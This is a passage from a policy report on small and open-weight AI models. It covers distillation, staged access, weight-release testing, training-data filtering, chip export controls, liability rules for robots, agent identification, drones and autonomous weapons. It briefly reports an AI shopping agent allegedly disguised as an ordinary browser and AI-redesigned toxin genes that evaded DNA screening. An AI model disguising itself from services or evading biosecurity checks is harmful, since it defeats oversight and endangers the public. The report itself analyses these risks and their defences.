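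Some dates in the agencies' advisory conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain part of the mismatch. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record doesn't show how much any one company relies on copying.

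The American government has mostly gathered and shared information so far:

- In April 2026, the White House promised in a memo to share intelligence with AI companies and to explore ways of holding the copiers accountable, as PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports.
- The same week, a House committee advanced a bill that would publish a list of offenders and let the president freeze their assets.
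- The security agencies' advisory followed in September. It recommends better detection, more sharing between companies, and subtly altered answers for suspected copiers.
- In October, two members of Congress proposed voluntary standards against copying, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Zhou notes that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its export blacklist for distillation. Companies are also slow to share information with competitors because they fear breaking antitrust law, and Just Security recommends official guidance that would permit such sharing. If a provider alters its answers to customers it suspects, an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

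There is limited evidence that the defences work. Reuters reported that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. However, Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, the same month.

A small model can learn from fairly little copied material, as Fara-7B did from fewer than 150,000 recordings. Developers of small models can also distil large open-weight models, so limits on distillation slow small models mostly by slowing the development of the large open ones they are distilled from.

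### Staged access to the strongest models

A developer can give a new model to selected users before everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let chosen companies and maintainers of important software use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. A provider can also restrict access less strictly, by offering the model to everyone but refusing advanced hacking requests from customers who have not proved that they do security work.

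Staged access works well until someone publishes a comparable model. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models on cyber tasks. At that lag, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's results on the Chrome flaws suggest that the hardest abilities take longer to match. A model that runs on a single gaming card would catch up between April 2027 and April 2028 if its lag were 12 to 24 months.

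Most of the early users also already have good security staff. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that efforts like Glasswing are important but not enough, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended. A hospital benefits from Glasswing only once its software suppliers have released fixes and someone has installed them.

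### Deciding not to publish weights

A company that withholds its model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't reverse publication. Careful testing beforehand is therefore worthwhile, and testers have to assume that some users will retrain the model.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before it published them in August 2025. The smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and to refuse no requests. It concluded that these versions stayed below its "High" danger level and added little to what other open-weight models could already do.

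Such a test covers only the methods known at the time, and better agent software may later get more out of the same weights. Comparing a model with other open models is also flawed, because each published model raises the baseline of danger against which the next is judged. Ten releases can each add little enough danger to pass but together add a lot.

A single company's restraint also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally good model two months later. But such restraint matters more for small models than one might expect, because so few companies make good ones.

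### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions. They focused on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Their filter first used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might be dangerous, then used a small language model to check the flagged ones more carefully. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

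The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The protection withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier kinds of protection could.

This is the most promising control for small models, because it stays in the weights after publication. It also fits the evidence that small models gain factual knowledge slowly even while their skills improve quickly. But it has several limits:

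- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompt, so the protection is weaker for an agent that can search for documents.
- Multiple-choice questions show what a model knows, not whether it would help someone in a laboratory.
- Qwen3-8B trained on about 65 times as much text. A model with that much data might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.
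- Filtering can't change the models that people have already downloaded.

Filtering is much less suitable for preventing hacking, because a model has to understand security flaws to repair them. Filtering would do nothing against fraud, which needs fluent writing but no secret knowledge.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of this computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

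These rules don't stop anybody from running a small model. The MacBook chips that Puri examined aren't subject to export restrictions and are fast enough to run many advanced models. The rules can slow training, especially the pre-training of the largest models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation have a nearer-term effect, because they interfere with the later training that developers use for smaller updates.

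Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the company told Reuters. The consultant Paul Triolo says Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres. Its Qwen models are among the most widely used small models. But a thousand H100 chips could pre-train a model like Qwen3-8B in about 52 days, and Alibaba could probably still find that much computing power without its overseas data centres. The loss would therefore hurt its small models mainly by weakening the teacher models used to train them.

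Enforcement is a weak point. Ansari notes that the controls rely on officials knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has reached another country, but give them no way to find out. In November, members of both parties pushed for stricter controls in the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The controls could also backfire in the longer term by pushing Chinese developers toward domestic chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first. But Z.AI and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and the United States would find it harder to slow down a Chinese industry that trains on domestic chips.

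### The adaptation buffer

Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability is useful only if somebody uses the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societies should work on reducing the harm from abilities that spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as more developers build advanced models.

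Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid. A government can keep watching the frontier because the newest models need enormous data centres, but a model with a fixed ability gets cheaper to build every year. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns enough soil to extract it from.

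Two things lengthen the buffer, an earlier warning and a longer lag:

buffer = warning before the frontier model arrives + lag until others have the ability

The table uses the lags given earlier and assumes, as an example, that testers can see an ability coming six months ahead.

| Who gets the ability | Lag | Buffer with six months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can run the largest open-weight models | 4 to 10 months | 10 to 16 months |
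| The same people, for cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months | 10 to 13 months |
| Anyone with one gaming card | 12 to 24 months | 18 to 30 months |

An organised criminal group can rent computing power, so it belongs in the first two rows, while a lone amateur who wants to stay offline belongs in the third. If testers discover an ability only after a model's release, the buffer is shorter than the lag. Toner warns that the buffer can also disappear if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

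Moonshot's longer release interval shows how much a restriction might add to the lag. Suppose each of its models is four months behind the frontier at release. Its newest model would then be seven months behind on average with a release every six months, and ten months behind with one every twelve, so the chip rule would add about three months. It would add less if another company published a good model between Moonshot's releases.

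Whether a year is enough depends on the defence. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but its customers may take years to install the fix, as the JadePuffer case showed. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was a record, and most of the world waited longer for its doses. Toner therefore wants some of the work to start before any attack, including checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and training the companies that run power and water networks.

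### The case for non-proliferation

Supporters of non-proliferation argue that if a model could help a small group start a pandemic, a single success might kill millions of people, and there are enough violent groups in the world that somebody would try. A policy that works 99 times out of 100 would therefore not be good enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose plan Toner criticises, would track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in technical safeguards.

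They also have a strong argument from irreversibility. A government that restricts a model unnecessarily can lift the restriction when better evidence comes in, after the world has lost a year of the model's benefits. If it wrongly allows publication, it can never recall the copies, and attackers can combine them with every later improvement in software and hardware.

Restrictions also don't have to be perfect. Many would-be attackers have little skill or patience, so a delay or an extra expense may be enough to make them give up. There are few companies to regulate, because only a few can train a good small model from scratch and even fewer can train the large models used to train it. And adaptation is slowest where the danger is greatest, as with biological attacks, because a country can't update its citizens' immune systems the way it updates software.

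### The case for open release

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation gains little time and has large, growing drawbacks. They think the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. To hold back a given ability, a government would have to license new models, restrict open weights and eventually limit even paid access to hosted models. These measures all burden people who have done nothing wrong, and the same demands would return with the next powerful technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also call the approach brittle, because one discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

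Past technologies give them some support. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later lifted most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find security flaws far faster than people can, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that these programs became mainly tools for defence.

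Open weights give users more privacy and independence from large companies than any hosted model can, and they let outside researchers study a model without asking its owner. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, came from researchers who could train, attack and publish their own models. It would also be dangerous for only a few companies and governments to hold the best AI, because they would gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

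A restriction on open models also has to be justified by the harm they add beyond what search engines and hosted models already make possible. The evidence does not fully support fears of this added harm. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to beginners on its main tasks.

### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less about time than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months" is about right for the largest open models on public tests, but the lag is longer on private tests and longer still for models that run on home computers. On the other side, Toner finds that many people who speak of non-proliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two, which she also supports.

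The case for a law against publishing models that fail a danger test is best in biology, where defences are slow and few ordinary users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. A developer could filter out that knowledge and still publish the rest of the model's abilities. The case is weaker in cybersecurity, since a hospital's IT staff need many of the same abilities as the people attacking it. For agents that send emails or operate a browser, a ban would take useful tools away from millions of people to delay frauds that criminals can already commit.

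## How can use be overseen when the model runs on the user's own device?

When no provider can see what users ask a model to do or close their accounts, oversight has to rely on things that are harder to hide, such as businesses with an address, machines operating on pavements and payments that pass through a bank.

Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a large model's weights doesn't immediately spread its abilities, because running it for many users requires specialised chips in data centres, where governments can intervene. Small models don't need those chips, so most of the responsibility for them has to move from their makers to the people who use them and the companies that sell products or services around them.

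### A delivery robot under EU law

Suppose a catering firm in the EU builds a wheeled robot from bought parts. The firm downloads a model with 8 billion parameters, retrains it on the firm's own recordings and sends the robot out to deliver lunches.

The company that published the model has few duties here. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, the firm that retrains the model would take over those duties only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining Qwen3-8B on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of that limit. Nearly all of the firm's duties come from building and using a machine.

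| Law | Applies from | If the firm only uses the robot | If it also sells copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | assess the risks, document the design, declare that it meets the safety rules | the same |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements for machines | by 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation | logs, human oversight and incident reports, if the AI counts as high-risk | the same |
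| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reports, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | none | fix security flaws, usually for at least five years; report exploited flaws within 24 hours |
| Product Liability Directive | products first sold or used after 9 December 2026 | pay for injuries and damage to private property | the same |

The firm must follow the safety rules even if it keeps the robot for its own use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer.

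The answer is less clear if the firm buys a finished robot and replaces its model. It has to repeat the safety assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker didn't plan, that adds or increases a danger, and that requires new protective measures such as guards. A retrained model that brakes too late increases a danger, but if the firm can solve the problem by limiting the robot's speed, the change may not count as substantial. Private people who modify their own machines for their own use don't become manufacturers.

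The regulation also leaves out the most obvious danger, the risks that vehicles cause on public roads, although it covers the vehicles themselves if they need no type approval. The firm must make sure that the robot's lid doesn't crush fingers and that its battery doesn't catch fire. National traffic law mostly governs whether and how fast the robot may cross a street.

### When the model itself needs an outside check

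Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. But six categories of machine need an outside assessor, according to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. They include machines with "self-evolving" machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", according to the Cristal Standards blog (2025). The term could cover only models that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common models whose weights stay fixed.

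A firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the model out of the safety function. For example, the model can choose a machine's route while a simple scanner cuts the motors when somebody gets too close.

The outside assessment also affects which AI rules apply, because AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs such an assessment. In July 2026, the European Union moved machines out of the AI Act's main high-risk system to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, machines will therefore have to meet the new general safety rules without the detailed AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, cautions that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission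 writes.

The date is different for a use that affects people's rights. If the firm used the same model to rank job applicants, the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from 2 December 2027.

### Who pays after an accident

Under the Product Liability Directive, a pedestrian injured by the robot must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the firm was careless. A court can order the firm to hand over evidence such as logs, and it must presume a defect if the firm refuses.

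The firm is responsible for the model as part of its robot. The company that published the weights probably isn't, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers may still argue about whether a large company ever publishes a model without a commercial purpose.

The directive is too new to have shown any effect on safety, and it doesn't require insurance. A firm with ten robots could go bankrupt after one serious accident and leave the victim unpaid. Compulsory insurance would protect the victim better, though a firm with a small fleet would probably pay more per robot than one with a large fleet.

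The Cyber Resilience Act's security duties apply if the firm supplies the robot to others, but not if it builds the robot only for itself. Since September 2026, companies that sell connected robots have had to report flaws that attackers are already using, even in products sold before then. They wouldn't have to report a flaw like those in Unitree's humanoid unless somebody had exploited it.

### The United States and China

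The United States has no national law that combines these duties. Injured people sue under state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over the Character.AI chatbot to go ahead. More than 20 states have rules for delivery robots, and the rules differ widely. Virginia's 2017 law, the first, set a weight limit of 50 pounds without cargo, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows 550.

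China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a firm that uses a model only internally. A robot on the street still needs local permission. In 2021, Beijing began to authorise named companies to run unmanned delivery vehicles in set areas. China's Civil Code also holds the makers of defective products liable.

In all three places, the catering firm is easy to find because its robot drives through the city every day, whereas a software agent can act without anyone knowing who runs it.

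### Identifying an agent and the person behind it

A website can't easily tell whether a person or a model is clicking. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, like a vehicle's number plate. It could link to information about the operator, the underlying system and past incidents. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes tools for reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions.

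An identifier alone doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan co-wrote, extends the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. For an agent that pays invoices, the process could work like this:

1. An identity provider confirms who the user is and issues a signed digital statement.
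2. The agent gets its own credential, with a secret key that stays on the user's device.
3. The user signs a permission, for example to pay three named suppliers up to €500 each until Friday.
4. The agent sends all three documents to the bank, which checks the signatures and the limits before it pays.

The method works just as well for an offline model that connects to the internet only to send the payment. The bank learns whose agent is paying and what that agent is allowed to do, but not which model made the decision, because the owner can replace the model and keep the key. Special chips could prove which software is running, but somebody would then have to decide which software is acceptable.

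Standards bodies have started turning these ideas into shared formats. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST launched an initiative on AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and limit their powers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, has been working on a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. Visa's 2025 system for shopping agents uses the same kind of signature.

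These systems are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce fraud. Checking a signature takes very little computation, but somebody has to run the register and decide who may join. If the largest websites accept only agents from a few approved companies, people who run open-weight models at home may lose access to those sites, even if their models are just as safe.

An agent that shows the same identifier everywhere also creates a surveillance risk, because websites can combine their records of what its owner reads and buys. Using a different identifier for each website would prevent that. The issuer of the identifiers could keep the owner's name and reveal it only under a court order.

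### When an operator refuses to identify an agent

A system of identifiers can't expose an agent whose operator doesn't take part. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser shopped on Amazon for users while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon knew which company to sue, but no company operates a small model that runs on a user's home computer. If that model works from screenshots, it also uses a real browser and a home internet connection.

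Websites can try to detect agents by looking for unnatural patterns of clicking, but they will also block some people by mistake. Suppose a website gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from undeclared agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. Each day it would block 9,000 visits from agents and 9,900 from people.

Checking the action is more useful to a service than guessing who is clicking. The service can let anyone read its pages but ask for identification before a large purchase, or limit how many messages a new account may send. An operator who refuses to identify an agent can then use it only for actions that do little damage.

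Most online payments in the EU already need two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, so an agent can fill in the form but its owner has to approve the payment. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where this check may not apply. Those payments differ in other ways too, so the check probably explains only part of the gap. The check takes users some time, and it fails when a criminal persuades the owner to approve the payment.

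App stores can check who made an agent, but only on devices that depend on them. Google announced in 2025 that it would require developers of apps for certified Android phones to verify their identity, beginning in four countries in September 2026. The free app catalogue F-Droid objected that this would threaten its existence, because many of its volunteer developers would have to register with Google. On most desktop computers, where larger models run, people can install what they like.

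### Standards, stop functions and logs for robots

Robot safety standards require a simple, separate system that prevents harm when the main one makes a mistake. They mostly don't address whether the model is intelligent enough. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the system that detects people to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year could still have up to three such failures a year. Even so, developers would struggle to show that a language model is this reliable. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or more than three years with 100 robots running day and night. A scanner with a few well-understood parts is much easier to analyse.

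Factories provide some evidence that the general approach works. A 2023 study by Larry Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. Most involved stationary robots, often during maintenance. However, the study can't separate the effect of standards from that of fences, and robots on pavements aren't fenced off from people.

A certified safety scanner often costs a few thousand dollars, several times the price of the $399 board that runs the model. Small makers also pay more per robot for outside assessment. A $50,000 assessment would add $5,000 to the cost of each robot in a fleet of ten, but only $5 in a fleet of 10,000. The European Union estimates that 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and it asks assessors to consider lower fees for them.

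A stop button that halts a machine immediately can be dangerous. A robot that stops in the middle of a crossing may cause an accident, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. The machine therefore needs a safe way to stop in each situation, such as rolling to the kerb or landing, and must be able to do so without help when it loses its connection. For autonomous mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisor who can stop the machine from a distance. If one person supervises 50 robots, however, the robots will still have to initiate most stops themselves.

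Event logs help investigators find out why a robot stopped too late. The regulation's safety annex requires records of changes to safety software to be kept for five years, and records of that software's safety decisions for one year. The robot model Ash makes about four decisions a second, or about 115,000 in an eight-hour shift. Saving a 50-kilobyte camera image with each decision would add almost 6 GB to the log per shift and show everyone who walked past. A robot can store far less by keeping images only from the seconds around a collision or an emergency stop.

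An owner who controls the computer can also change the log. The software can make changes detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, and regularly sending the latest code to an insurer. The insurer sees no images, but a changed entry no longer matches the code. This doesn't help if the owner never switches the log on.

### Drones that broadcast who they are

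Drones already have a working system of identifiers. Since 2024, most new drones above 250 grams in the EU have had to broadcast their operator's registration number, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. The United States has a similar rule called Remote ID. The signal comes from a small transmitter, so it works regardless of which model flies the drone or whether the model is online.

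There is little evidence that the broadcasts have made flying safer. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID. The aviation authority was still working on a system to give police a drone owner's details quickly.

Owners of older drones can buy an add-on transmitter from about $100, which is cheap for a business but a lot for a hobbyist who builds a $150 drone. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can see where an American pilot is standing. A US appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the rule in 2022.

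A smuggler can leave the transmitter out of a drone, but the signals from other drones still help the police concentrate on the ones that don't broadcast. This works best around an airport or a prison, where every such drone is suspicious.

The rules for a drone's AI will come from aviation law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, EU aviation regulators must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write their own rules for safety components.

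### Autonomous weapons after the November talks

None of these product rules covers weapons. The Machinery Regulation excludes them, along with machines built for the military or police, and the AI Act excludes military uses. The law of war still applies, so an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But no treaty deals specifically with weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval.

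Countries have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Any country can block a decision there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the result, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

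A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts who will draft the accord may recommend making it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

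Cheap onboard models make regulating autonomous weapons more urgent and a treaty harder to enforce. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get autonomous weapons that target people unless countries ban such weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These groups don't sign treaties, and the software that lets a camera drone follow a cyclist can also be used to follow a target. Inspectors would struggle to verify even an army's compliance, because a single setting may determine whether a drone needs human approval to attack.

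Landmines were just as cheap and easy to make, and a treaty still helped. When the same UN forum failed to agree on a ban in the 1990s, Canada and other countries negotiated a treaty elsewhere and signed it in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, partly because countries cleared mines and destroyed stockpiles, but casualties have since risen. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly stop many armies and manufacturers from treating these weapons as normal, although countries could not destroy the software as they destroyed stockpiled mines.

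### Preparing for harm that gets through

Some operators will always ignore registration, standards and treaties. The adaptation buffer described earlier gives society time to prepare for them. Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible preparations by the stage they address, from the harmful use of AI, through the initial harm, to its wider effects. Society can make the use harder or riskier (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or reduce the damage afterwards (remedy).

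One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff and steal sensitive information. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by letting only a few employees see the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. It can also limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones.

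Some popular measures work badly. A 2025 study of about 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health found that training staff to recognise deceptive emails lowered the failure rate in simulated attacks by only 1.7%. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this kind of training, but they make no claims about how well particular measures work. Puri recommends more education about AI.

Technical defences have a better record. Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, said in 2018 that it knew of none who had lost control of a work account to a deceptive email since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. Google reported this result itself. A key costs roughly $25 to $50 and protects the account however well a model writes the email, because the key doesn't work on a fake website.

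Installing fixes quickly matters more now that AI agents can try to exploit old flaws so cheaply. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2024, the security company Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. Even 174 days is a long time, and part of the difference may reflect how serious the listed flaws are.

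Automatic updates are quicker and suit small firms without IT staff, but they can spread a mistake just as quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppliers can reduce this risk by updating a small share of machines first. Automatic updates also give a few large suppliers access to millions of devices.

Americans lost $2.9 billion to business email scams in 2023, according to an FBI figure cited by Puri. Banks can stop some of these payments without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the email. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell customers before a transfer if the recipient's name doesn't match the account number.

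Fast action can also recover money. In 2023, an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in about 3,000 fraud cases worth $758 million, and the banks froze $538 million, or 71%. The team handles only cases that victims report quickly, so the rate would be lower for fraud in general. Banks already see these payments, which limits the extra surveillance needed. The main risk is that a wrong alert blocks somebody's rent or wages, so customers need a quick way to appeal.

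**Guarded laboratory supplies.** A model can describe how to make a virus, but its user still needs the DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These voluntary checks are easy to get around. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders from MIT researchers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

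Better software can close some of the gaps. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign the genes for toxins so that suppliers' screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Free screening programs keep costs down for small suppliers, but an expert still has to examine the alerts. Some programs compare encrypted sequences to keep customers' research secret. Unless the law requires all suppliers to screen, the careful ones spend time on checks and lose customers to those that don't.

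**Incident reporting.** Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on a 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The rule works partly because there are few such companies and a crash is hard to hide.

Private agents make smaller mistakes in far greater numbers. Automatic reports from every computer would end the privacy that makes local models attractive, but voluntary reports may be enough to spot a common fault. In the earlier example of 100 wrong payments a day, an agency would receive about 30 reports a month if only 1% of affected owners sent one. It could then ask the developer for a fix and warn the banks without collecting other users' logs.
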